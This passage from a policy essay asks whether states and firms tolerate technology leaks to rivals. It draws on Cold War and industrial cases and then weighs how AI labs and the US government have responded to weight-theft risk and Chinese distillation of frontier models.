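Suppose China suddenly stops putting military pressure on Taiwan. Critics who had given a secret deal a 5% chance might think China was 50% likely to stop if there was a deal and 2% likely if there wasn't. They should now think a deal about 57% likely. If there had also been months of public talks with a 20% chance of succeeding on their own, they should think a deal only about 14% likely.

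Joseph and Malis call such a public action a cover story. In their main case, Guatemala in 1954, they argue that the Eisenhower administration took public steps partly to explain away a change of government that the CIA was bringing about. A cover story suits a leak because it can mislead critics at home without misleading the rival, which knows why it made the concession. But it explains only the concession, and if the same critics saw China's best model suddenly catch up, they would want an explanation for that too.

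### Private hints and back channels

The simplest private sign is a remark over dinner. An American official might tell a Chinese diplomat that the labs are unlikely to fix all their security problems this year, and that everyone is hoping for a quiet summer around Taiwan. If asked about it later, the official can say it was small talk. The diplomat now has evidence Congress doesn't have, but the two governments still have no common knowledge of a deal.

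The official sacrifices nothing by making the remark, and one who wanted China to steal a sabotaged model would say the same thing. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make what a speaker tells the first either more or less credible. Some promises are more believable in public because the speaker would suffer for breaking them. The official at dinner has given up that credibility to keep the message secret.

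A back channel, a private line of communication between governments, could address the doubts more thoroughly. Officials could say which model China could take, what they wanted in return and when the supply would stop. They could also answer questions, and exchange small favours first to show that they meant it. The United States and the Soviet Union used such a channel to end the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, while in public the president promised only not to invade Cuba.

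That was a secret negotiation, and a leak arranged in the same way would be one too, because the parties would have stated their terms instead of bargaining tacitly. The dinner remark is a borderline case. Schelling's definition of tacit bargaining covers incomplete as well as impossible communication, and the two sides would still have to work out from each other's actions how much technology a quiet summer was worth.

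Once two governments can discuss a leak in private, the leak no longer needs to send the rival a message and only has to deliver the model. Its advantage over giving China the model directly is that Congress, US allies and most of the lab's own staff may believe that China stole it.

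## Past cases of states and firms that let technology leak

Some older cases, mostly from the Cold War, are documented well enough to show what the owner of a technology knew about a leak and what it did about it. The company cases are less dramatic than the state ones, but the managers' motives are easier to establish because they had less to hide.

### Missing uranium in Pennsylvania

In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) checked the inventory of a factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and found that its stock of highly enriched uranium was smaller than recorded. Such uranium can fuel a submarine or a bomb. The factory belonged to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made reactor fuel from uranium that the AEC owned. By early 1966 the AEC put the total loss since the plant opened at 178 kg. According to Roger Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, a guide to 42 declassified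 documents, the AEC could not attribute 93.8 kg of this to any known kind of waste.

Suspicion fell on Israel. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, was a committed supporter of Israel who did business there and knew several of its intelligence officers. In September 1968 four Israelis visited the plant, including Rafi Eitan, who later handled the spy Jonathan Pollard. Shapiro denied any diversion and was never charged.

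The AEC had made theft easy to miss. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1967), which audits the government for Congress, traced the problem to a 1955 policy. The AEC had assumed that companies, "as prudent businessmen", would look after material they would have to pay for if they lost it, and that criminal penalties would deter thieves. It therefore gave NUMEC no definite standards for keeping account of the material. AEC inspectors kept finding NUMEC's records inadequate, but the agency mostly responded with suggestions. The GAO thought the AEC should have considered stationing an inspector at the plant.

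NUMEC also handled so much uranium that small measurement errors could hide a large loss. By the end of 1966 it had received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An error of half a percent would be about 109 kg, more than the unexplained loss.

In February 1966 AEC staff warned the commissioners that the agency's accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty" and might not reveal a systematic diversion. The same day, the AEC's chairman told Congress that there was no evidence or suspicion of a crime and so no need to involve the FBI. Mattson found no sign that the AEC or the FBI had looked for evidence. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June, they asked about his ties to Israel but not about the missing uranium.

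Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, say that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) talked the FBI out of a criminal investigation because the AEC feared that publicity would expose its poor control over bomb material and set back nuclear power. Gilinsky had been a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work.

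The CIA's director, Richard Helms, by contrast, wrote to the attorney general in April 1968 to ask for an investigation, apparently after the agency had found traces of enriched uranium near Israel's reactor at Dimona. The FBI tapped Shapiro's phone and advised the AEC to end his access to secrets. The AEC declined, and the FBI dropped the case in 1969.

Those traces are the best evidence that Israel got the uranium. Officials said in the 1970s that the traces matched material from the US enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Mattson argues that the sample was 97.7% enriched, a level that only Portsmouth produced and only for naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. The uranium that the US had openly sent to Israel was 93% enriched. The CIA has not released its measurements, so outsiders cannot check them.

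The other evidence is weaker. In 1980 a former worker told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen colleagues loading uranium canisters onto a truck, with papers that listed Israel as the destination. He had waited fifteen years to report this and was in a dispute with the plant's new owner. Charles Keller, who had led the AEC's outside checks on the plant's accounts, thought sloppy work probably explained the loss, but added that a thief would choose exactly this kind of plant.

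In 1978 the General Accounting Office reviewed the NUMEC affair again and wrote that it "cannot say whether or not there was a diversion", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. The CIA and the FBI had refused to give the office the documents it needed. Gilinsky and Mattson are convinced that Israel stole the uranium. Their circumstantial case is strong, but it depends heavily on a measurement that is still secret.

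The record clearly supports a finding that the AEC was negligent before 1965, because it knew the accounts were poor and had the power to demand better ones. Wilful blindness describes its later conduct well, since it had reason to wonder about theft and to fear the answer, and it discouraged the inquiry that might have found out whether theft had occurred. Still, the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness would require that the commissioners thought theft very probable, and the documents don't show that they did.

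There is much less evidence of toleration. In 1977 members of Congress asked whether President Johnson had let Israel take the uranium, and a senior CIA official replied that the files available to him contained no sign of it. Helms's request for an investigation also counts against the idea that the CIA had arranged a transfer.

President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to keep public attention "away from the CIA's information" that summer, partly because of a diplomatic trip to the Middle East. But he was covering up a possible theft from the 1960s, which is different from allowing one.

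### Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. In September 1974 he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. Late that year, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), FDO's partners gave him German centrifuge designs to translate, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them. He left the Netherlands in December 1975 and became a central figure in Pakistan's bomb programme. In 2004 he admitted passing nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

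Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO because he was asking about technical matters outside his own projects. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported him and later lost his job. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that the firm had dismissed Veerman because of his reports, according to a minister's letter to parliament.

Dutch public broadcaster VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) reported that Khan had stolen much more advanced technology than the public knew, and that Dutch ministers had hidden this from parliament since 1979. An official inquiry from that year became public only in December 2005, though parliament had discussed an adapted version in 1980, according to the Dutch government's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

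The Dutch failure to stop Khan may have been deliberate rather than negligent. In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who had been economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, said that the Dutch had held back in both years because the CIA wanted to learn more about Khan's activities (Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005)). Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reported that, in his account, the Americans' advice was "Let him go, we will follow him".

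Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was recalling events from up to thirty years earlier and had heard of the request second-hand. According to Rediff's *CIA asked Dutch govt not to act against A Q Khan* (2005), the Dutch security service asked his ministry not to act, and he began his explanation with "I think". The US State Department declined to discuss the claim, saying it dealt with "events long in the past" (Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*).

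Other accounts support the claim but give different dates. The Carnegie Endowment's chronology puts two American requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, the New York Times reported much the same in December 2004, months before Lubbers spoke.

Khan was still working in the Netherlands for most of 1975, so arresting him then might have stopped him from taking at least some of the designs to Pakistan. By the late 1970s the designs had already left the Netherlands, so arresting him on a later visit would have removed an important engineer from Pakistan's programme but would not have recovered the drawings.

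Dutch leniency continued after a court convicted Khan in 1983. Judge Anita Leeser sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court quashed the verdict because of procedural errors, and the government let the matter drop. Leeser said in 2005 that the court's file on Khan had disappeared and that "we just don't lose things like that", Dawn reported. The head of the Dutch security service also approved at least one later visit by Khan. These events are consistent with officials protecting an intelligence operation, but officials who simply wanted to forget a humiliating case might have done the same.

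It seems more likely than not that the CIA asked the Dutch at least once to leave Khan at large. If so, both governments tolerated his activities from then on. It is much less certain that they did so early enough to affect the original theft. Nothing in Lubbers's account suggests that either government wanted Pakistan to have the technology. They apparently expected to learn about the programme by following Khan, and may have thought they could stop it later.

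By 1986 the US had another reason to avoid a quarrel with Pakistan, because the two countries were arming the Afghan resistance against the Soviet Union. Lubbers did not give this as the reason for the request, but it may have made the CIA's argument easier to accept in Washington.

### Faulty designs for the KGB

The Soviet Union stole American technology on a large scale, and for years the US government made little effort to detect it. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology, with officers abroad known as Line X. *Duping the Soviets*, by Gus Weiss, an economist on the National Security Council staff, is the best insider account.

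During the détente of the early 1970s, when the superpowers were trying to improve relations, Soviet delegations toured American factories. According to Weiss, about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. One visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. When Weiss and a few colleagues warned of a possible organised campaign, intelligence officials replied that they had "no requirements and no interest".

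This looks like negligence. Détente gave officials a motive not to examine the evidence closely, but Weiss doesn't show that anyone avoided it for that reason. He had also been pressing for tighter controls, so he had some interest in making the doubters look foolish.

The government's attitude changed when it got proof. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel the French called Farewell, evaluated what Line X brought in and gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents. He already had a contact in the French service, who had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

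The documents named more than 200 Line X officers, showed that Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its collection targets, and listed the items it still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to CIA director William Casey that the US supply some of those items itself, in versions that would pass inspection and fail later. He thought the plan would work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything else they had stolen.

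Weiss says the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department carried out the plan with help from American companies. The Soviets put altered computer chips in military equipment and flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and they used defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The US also told its allies about the KGB's network. They expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which ended Line X's work in Europe.

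The best-known part of the story, an explosion, is also the most doubtful. William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) that the sabotage caused "a huge explosion in Siberia". Weiss's own account mentions the turbines but no explosion. He was writing for a CIA journal and may not have been free to tell everything, but he was keen to show how well the plan had worked, and an explosion would have been his best example.

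Some of Weiss's other claims should also be treated with caution. He had proposed the operation, and he gives no measure of the damage it did. He writes that the Soviet space shuttle was "a rejected NASA design", although it looked very much like the one NASA built.

There is good evidence that the Soviets ran a large programme to steal technology and that the US used Vetrov's documents to break it up. There is fairly good evidence that the US passed on some altered products, but the evidence on how much harm they did is poor.

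The US fed the KGB faulty designs, which resembles a disguised transfer except that the US wanted the Soviets to end up with technology that did not work. The Soviets may still have gained some useful technology, because a faulty chip has to work for a while to pass inspection.

When the US learned that its main rival was stealing some of its most valuable technology, it sabotaged what it could, got the spies expelled and tightened its controls. There is no sign that anyone in Washington considered letting the thefts continue for the sake of better relations.

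### Spy satellites

The superpowers learned to tolerate each other's spy satellites, though at first this seemed unlikely because the Soviet Union was very protective of its airspace. In 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended US flights over the Soviet heartland. By 1962 both countries had satellites that could photograph the other, and both knew it, according to War on the Rocks.

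*Surveillance from Space*, in the October 1963 Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Soviets' official legal position was still that gathering intelligence by satellite was espionage under all circumstances. The US replied that it had a right to know about preparations for war inside a closed society. Meanwhile, the Soviets were flying their own photographic satellite, Zenit, a version of the spacecraft that carried the first cosmonaut, according to American Heritage.

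For the first few years the Soviet Union may have been unable to stop the American satellites. But by the end of the 1960s both sides had tested weapons that could attack satellites, and neither used them against the other's satellites. This is good evidence that both tolerated the leak, because they continued to allow it after they became able to stop it.

The American government kept quiet about its reconnaissance satellites partly to make it easier for the Soviet Union to tolerate them. Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* includes internal records of the debate over how much to reveal. Officials who opposed greater openness often said that the Soviet Union and other countries would react badly. The Soviets knew about the satellites, but a public American announcement might have forced them to respond. Carson found the same kind of silence in secret wars.

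The two governments eventually put part of the arrangement in writing. In their 1972 arms control agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. According to The Space Review, US officials had surprisingly little doubt that satellites could check compliance.

The United States and the Soviet Union each gained more from their own satellites than they lost to the other's, or at least behaved as if they did. Good photographs could also calm exaggerated fears. One of the first U-2 flights had found far fewer Soviet heavy bombers than the Americans expected, which ended fears of a "bomber gap". The Soviets may not have welcomed that discovery, since looking stronger than they were had some advantages.

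This is the most certain example among the state cases of main rivals tolerating leaks to each other, and it lasted for decades. But the leaked information was about the other side's forces. A rival can use a photograph of a missile silo to locate the missile and estimate its size, but not to learn how to build one.

### Steel mills that helped their competitors

Companies give more direct evidence about sharing technology with rivals. In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel studied American mini-mills, small steel plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. From the approximately 40 producers at the time, he selected the four largest, six others at random, and Quanex, which people in the industry had described as unusual. He and his colleagues interviewed managers at all eleven, mostly by phone.

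Ten of the eleven steel mills said they routinely traded private know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he knew at another mill. Some firms trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent people to help set up equipment. Only Quanex refused, saying it had nothing to learn from the other mills and that secrecy was normal among the specialty steel makers it saw as its real competitors.

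The managers knew about the trading and approved of it within general guidelines, but they expected something in return. A manager at Chaparral, one of the largest firms, said, "If they don't let us in we won't let them in". Nobody kept exact accounts, but engineers stopped helping people who had nothing to offer. They also withheld anything they thought vital to their own firm.

Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece is worth *R* to a firm when both firms have it, and an extra Δ*R* when only one does. The payoffs to the first firm are:

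| | The other firm shares | The other firm keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| The first firm shares | 2*R* | *R* |
| The first firm keeps its secret | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

In a single exchange, each firm does better by taking the other's know-how and giving nothing. Over many exchanges, both firms do better by sharing if 2*R* is more than *R* + Δ*R*, that is, if *R* is larger than Δ*R*. Suppose *R* is 10 and Δ*R*, the gain from exclusive possession, is 4. Each firm gets 20 if both share and 14 if neither does. If Δ*R* is 15 instead, each gets 25 by keeping its know-how secret, which is more than the 20 it would get if both shared.

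The model helps explain what engineers in the aerospace industry told von Hippel and his students. They normally traded know-how freely, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and started trading the same know-how again after somebody won it. During those few months, a rival had no time to work it out independently, so having it exclusively was worth much more.

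Firms sometimes misjudged this. Only one mill could roll a particular steel shape, which earned it an extra $140 per ton at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 per ton to make. The mill kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Von Hippel could check who had invented what by asking several firms, but he had only their own accounts of how they traded know-how. The ten firms' accounts were detailed and very similar, so the pattern is probably real. Eleven firms in one industry cannot show how common such trading is elsewhere, but his pilot interviews suggested that it was widespread in aerospace and rare among powdered-metal producers, and that engineers in some industries did it half secretly.

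The mini-mills tolerated leaks to rivals and often cooperated with them openly, though this would have been hard to recognise from outside. Von Hippel notes that the economist Edwin Mansfield found that industrial secrets reached other firms quickly and assumed that the inventors were losing out. Some of those apparent leaks may have been trades between firms.

### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

The economic historian Robert Allen found that firms were even more open in the Cleveland iron district of northern England. Between about 1850 and 1875, ironmasters there saved fuel by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them. Some of them presented their new designs and performance results at meetings of professional societies and in print, where any competitor could learn from them. Each firm could then use the results from earlier furnaces to build the next one a little taller.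 Allen called this process "collective invention".

Allen was puzzled that firms would give away their furnace designs. If better furnaces made iron cheaper to produce, competition would push down its price, and the firms that had shared their designs would earn less. He suggested that some owners cared about their reputations, or that they could not have kept the designs secret anyway. Sharing may also have been profitable in special circumstances. For example, an ironmaster who owned local ore deposits would gain if every furnace in the district became better at using that ore.

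These explanations imply different intentions. An owner who could not hide his furnace was unable to stop the leak, while one who hoped to raise the value of his ore tolerated or even encouraged it. Von Hippel also suggested that the firms may have traded their best know-how privately and published only what had lost its value. Such trades would be hard to detect in written records, so the motives in Cleveland remain uncertain.

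Later research has found many similar cases. According to Bessen and Nuvolari, most were confined to one area and a limited time, but they led to major improvements in textile machinery, steam engines, and iron and steel. Sharing can therefore matter greatly to an industry even when no single disclosure is decisive.

### When a software company gains from piracy

A company may also gain when others copy its product, even if it gets no know-how in return. In *Software Piracy* (1991), the business scholars Kathleen Conner and Richard Rumelt modelled a software firm that decides how hard its program is to copy. Customers can buy the program, copy it or do without. Better protection leads some copiers to buy the program and others to give it up.

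Conner and Rumelt showed that a software firm may earn more by leaving a program unprotected against copying if the program becomes more useful as more people have it, and that its customers can be better off too. Many programs are like this, because users can exchange files and help one another. If a program is worth the same however many people use it, the firm gains nothing from the people who copy it.

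Suppose 1,000 businesses would buy a firm's program, and 1,000 students would copy it but never pay. The program is worth $50 to a business, plus 5 cents for every user. With perfect copy protection there are 1,000 users, so the firm can charge $100 and take in $100,000. If it lets the students copy, there are 2,000 users, and it can charge $150 and take in $150,000.

This works only if most of the businesses keep paying. At $150 each, the firm needs at least 667 buyers to match its earlier income, so it earns less than before if more than a third of its customers also start copying.

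A firm that left its program unprotected for this reason would be tolerating piracy, or even encouraging it. But the model only shows when this would be profitable. Showing that a particular firm did it would require evidence of why its managers chose weak protection. They might instead have wanted to avoid the cost of copy protection, or complaints from customers who found it a nuisance.

The copiers in the model are also users of the program, not competitors who study it to build their own. The students help the firm by making its product more popular. A rival that copied the code and sold a competing program would take customers away, which would make the argument for leniency much weaker.

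### What made toleration pay

The cases differ in what the owner stood to gain, who received the technology and how important it was.

| Case | What the record best supports | Possible advantage to the owner | Who received it | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC | Negligence, then probably wilful blindness | The AEC avoided a scandal | Israel, a friendly state, if anyone | Material for bombs |
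| Khan | Negligence, then probably toleration | Intelligence, and perhaps good relations with an ally | Pakistan, a US partner | A way to make material for bombs |
| Farewell | Negligence, then deception | Sabotage of Soviet projects | The main rival | Valuable technology, later in faulty versions |
| Spy satellites | Toleration | Freedom to use its own satellites | The main rival | Information about forces |
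| Mini-mills | Toleration and open trading | Know-how in return | Direct competitors | Mostly small improvements |
| Cleveland | Unclear | Reputation, and perhaps more valuable ore | Direct competitors | Gradual improvements in design |
| Software piracy | Toleration, in theory | A larger and more valuable market | Users | Copies of a finished product |

Reciprocity is the best-supported reason for tolerating a leak to a rival. It explains why the superpowers tolerated each other's satellites and why mini-mills let rivals visit. Each side had something the other wanted and could stop cooperating at any time, by attacking a satellite or refusing the next visit. The CIA apparently needed nothing from Khan himself and left him alone to gain information by watching him.

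None of these states or firms knowingly let its main rival take a decisive technology in working order. The Soviet Union was the main rival in the Farewell affair, but the US acted against the thefts once it had proof. The technology in the Khan case was decisive, but Pakistan was not a rival of the Netherlands or the US. The mini-mills helped their direct competitors but withheld what they thought was vital.

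This is some evidence that such toleration is rare, but seven cases are too few to rule it out. A successful example would be particularly hard to find, because the owner would want to keep it secret and the rival would not want to admit needing help. Reports that the CIA had asked the Dutch to spare Khan appeared in 2004 and 2005, roughly twenty to thirty years after the requests they described.

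Von Hippel's model gives a better reason to expect such cases to be rare. A decisive technology is worth much more to a country or company if its rival does not have it, so Δ*R* is large and sharing it would leave the owner worse off. An owner might still let a rival have it in return for something else, such as peace, but only if it valued that more than its lead.

Khan's later career also shows that an owner who lets technology leak to one recipient risks its spreading to others. If the CIA did ask the Dutch to leave him free, it was probably thinking about Pakistan, but inspectors later found centrifuges in Iran and Libya that used the technology he had taken from the Netherlands.

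## What labs and governments have done about AI leaks

No government has opened its files on AI leaks, so the evidence is thinner than for NUMEC or Khan. But the labs and the US government have had about two years to respond to one kind of leak, and their response is evidence of what they wanted. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI as early as 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

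### What each explanation predicts

An owner should behave differently depending on whether it cannot stop a leak, neglects it or tolerates it.

| | Inability | Negligence | Toleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on security | High, and rising with the threat | Low for the danger the owner itself describes | Respectable, with gaps where the favoured rival gets in |
| Audits | The owner asks for them and acts on them | Rare, or nobody acts on them | The owner steers them away from the leak |
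| Prosecutions | Whenever a suspect is within reach | Few, with no clear pattern | Officials drop those that would hurt the favoured rival |
| Public warnings | Early and specific | Late | None, or vague ones |
| Response to a known leak | The owner closes it, and the rival finds another way in | Slow | The leak stays open for as long as it is useful |

An owner that tolerated a leak might still issue a public warning as cover, because a warning takes little money or effort. Closing the leak is better evidence that the owner didn't tolerate it, since that usually means spending money or time, or losing customers.

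### Why two labs might both stay lax

Frontier labs warn that their technology could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, but their security is at SL3 or just below. Competition could explain this mismatch even if no lab wants a leak.

Suppose two labs share a market worth 100. If both secure their models, they get 50 each. If either is lax, a foreign rival steals a model and takes 20, which leaves 80 for the two labs. If both are lax, they get 40 each. If only one is lax, it releases products faster than the careful one and gets 60 of the 80. In each cell, Lab A's payoff comes first.

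| | Lab B secures its models | Lab B stays lax |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A secures its models | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| Lab A stays lax | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by being lax and 50 by being careful. If B is lax, A gets 40 by being lax and 20 by being careful. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 40 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

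Neither lab wants the theft. If all the thieves gave up, two lax labs would share the whole 100 and each would be 10 better off. An owner that tolerated the leak for some advantage would want the thieves to continue.

A rule that applied to both labs could solve the problem. If the government fined a lax lab 25, that lab would get 35 instead of 60 against a careful competitor, and 15 instead of 40 against a lax one. Each lab would then do better by being careful, whatever the other did. A fine of 15 would be enough only if each lab expected the other to be careful, because against a lax competitor a lab would still get 25 by being lax and 20 by being careful.

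The labs might also manage without a fine, because they compete year after year. Each could promise to stay careful as long as the other did. A lab that broke this promise would gain 10 in the first year and lose 10 in every later year, so both should keep it if they expect to compete for more than one further year. But each lab would have to see how careful the other is. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the labs' safety practices, pointed out in 2025 that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security, even if it wants to. Its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners.

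The game leaves out the fact that a lab does not suffer all the harm from a theft. Miles Brundage noted in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hack the public never learns about may harm users and national security without harming the company. Even labs that trusted each other completely might therefore spend too little on security.

Second, not every precaution slows a lab down much. The game can explain why a lab does not cut its research systems off from the internet, but it does little to explain flaws that a small outside team can find. Harjas writes that security start-ups have broken into frontier labs within hours.

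### What the labs have planned and done

Labs' published safety policies are evidence that they think about security in roughly this way. In 2025 AI Lab Watch compared the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three allowed the labs to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. Anthropic's reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would then be small". Lab A is in the same position in the right-hand column of the table, where Lab B is already lax and Lab A achieves little by being careful alone.

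AI Lab Watch found that the companies planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI:

- OpenAI's standard was vague, and sounded like SL2 or slightly better.
- Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 for systems that could do AI research with almost no human involvement, but repeatedly stressed that this was only a recommendation.
- Anthropic said its standard would stop most attackers, but excluded states that specifically targeted it and many of its own insiders. It promised protection against states at a later stage, without details.

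Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still made similar exceptions.

AI Lab Watch thought that reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. A lab that waits until it has a model that needs SL5 will therefore be too late. None of the three labs seemed to be preparing in time. This is better evidence of negligence than a low rating on any given day, because preparing early is cheaper than upgrading in a hurry.

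Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at the labs had said to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already". By his account, they thought China could take something if it really wanted it, and they saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying.

This account is second-hand and anonymous, and the staff said "probably", so they may have been assuming the worst, as security people often do. If they were right about China's abilities, their account best fits labs being unable to prevent theft. People whose employer wanted the leak would not normally describe their job as getting in the thief's way. The interview's written introduction adds, in its own words rather than Kokotajlo's, that the labs are "not even trying that hard" because effective measures would slow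 them down.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, was more critical in December 2026. According to Faisal, she thinks the labs' spending on cybersecurity does not match their own warnings about risk. Mehta quotes her as saying they "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". The mismatch she describes suggests negligence, though its size is hard to judge without spending figures. Requiring labs to do more is also the remedy for the two labs in the game.

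The labs have taken some steps to prevent leaks. According to Constantin, who relays a Financial Times investigation from November 2026, OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated public meeting rooms from private ones. A 24-year FBI veteran runs its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and has warned investors that people keep applying for jobs there under false identities. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its main AI lab.

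Most of these measures deal with spies inside the labs and take little of researchers' time. Experts say the measures that would slow researchers down more, such as cutting systems off from outside networks, are still missing, a pattern one would expect from the game.

OpenAI has also asked for industry-wide rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers of frontier models, and the firms that host and use them, to secure the systems they control. A lab caught in the game would want such rules, unlike one that welcomed leaks. But asking for a rule is much easier than obeying one, so OpenAI's position would be more convincing if the company supported a specific and expensive standard.

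### How much better the labs could do

If nobody could protect a model from a strong state, the labs' failure to do so would reflect inability rather than a choice. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argued in early 2025 that protecting weights is feasible. He accepted that attackers have enormous advantages and that a company could not accept a security measure that halved its speed, but he thought weights are unusually easy to protect.

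A large model's weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions. Engineers could therefore build a data centre that lets small, expected kinds of traffic in and out and triggers an inspection for anything else. Moving the weights would require several people to agree. Brundage compared this to protecting the private keys that underpin secure websites. A stolen key could be worth billions of dollars, and billions of people depend on the system every day, yet the companies that hold the keys routinely keep them safe.

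He thought it would be too expensive to protect most algorithmic secrets, because employees can carry them out in their heads.

Brundage's argument also depends on technology that was not ready. One important component was confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. It did not yet work for models as large as the ones labs sell, and nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. He wanted governments and philanthropists to help pay for the research, because every lab would benefit but no single lab had enough reason to fund it.

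If Brundage is right, whether weak security looks like inability or negligence depends on whether one considers a single lab or the labs and the government together. A single lab may be unable to afford protection against China while its competitors go without it. Together, the labs and the government could probably afford to protect the most important weights, but they have been slow to try. For algorithmic secrets, inability is the better explanation no matter who pays.

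### How the labs responded to distillation

Distillation is the best test of the labs' intentions, because they have long known about it and can see at least some of it happening. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When it banned their accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot.

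Anthropic has since built systems to detect distillation, made it harder to open the kinds of accounts that distillers use most, and begun working to make its models' answers less useful for training. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that distillers may adapt by buying conversations other people have had with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct attack.

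Labs earn some money from distillation, since the copiers pay for at least some of their use. If the average exchange brought in five cents, the 16 million exchanges would have earned Anthropic about $800,000. Even at a dollar each, the total would be $16 million, a poor reason for a leading AI company to help three competitors.

By early April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Sharing makes sense for all three because a copier that one lab bans can move to another. It also doesn't slow their research, so the labs can cooperate on it more easily than on security measures that do.

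The labs seem unable to stop the copying, though they also seem to have been somewhat negligent at the start. When they close the copiers' accounts, the copiers open new ones. The labs could probably stop more of the copying by requiring every customer to prove their identity, but they would lose honest customers too.

### What Washington did

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract capabilities from American labs. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official account, a joint advisory on distillation.

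The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". To get round the labs' ban on customers in China, the companies used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers.

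The agencies said only that Beijing was likely aware of the copying, which does not mean that it ordered the copying or helped with it. They made a stronger claim about the effects, calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI, but Toner doubted that it was the main reason Chinese firms keep up.

The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or got the dates wrong. The discrepancy does little to weaken the finding that large-scale copying took place, which the labs had reported independently.

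The agencies advised labs to look for suspicious patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make copying less useful. Altering answers is a milder form of what the US did in the 1980s, when it passed faulty designs to the KGB. Officials who wanted China to have better models would be unlikely to recommend spoiling its training data.

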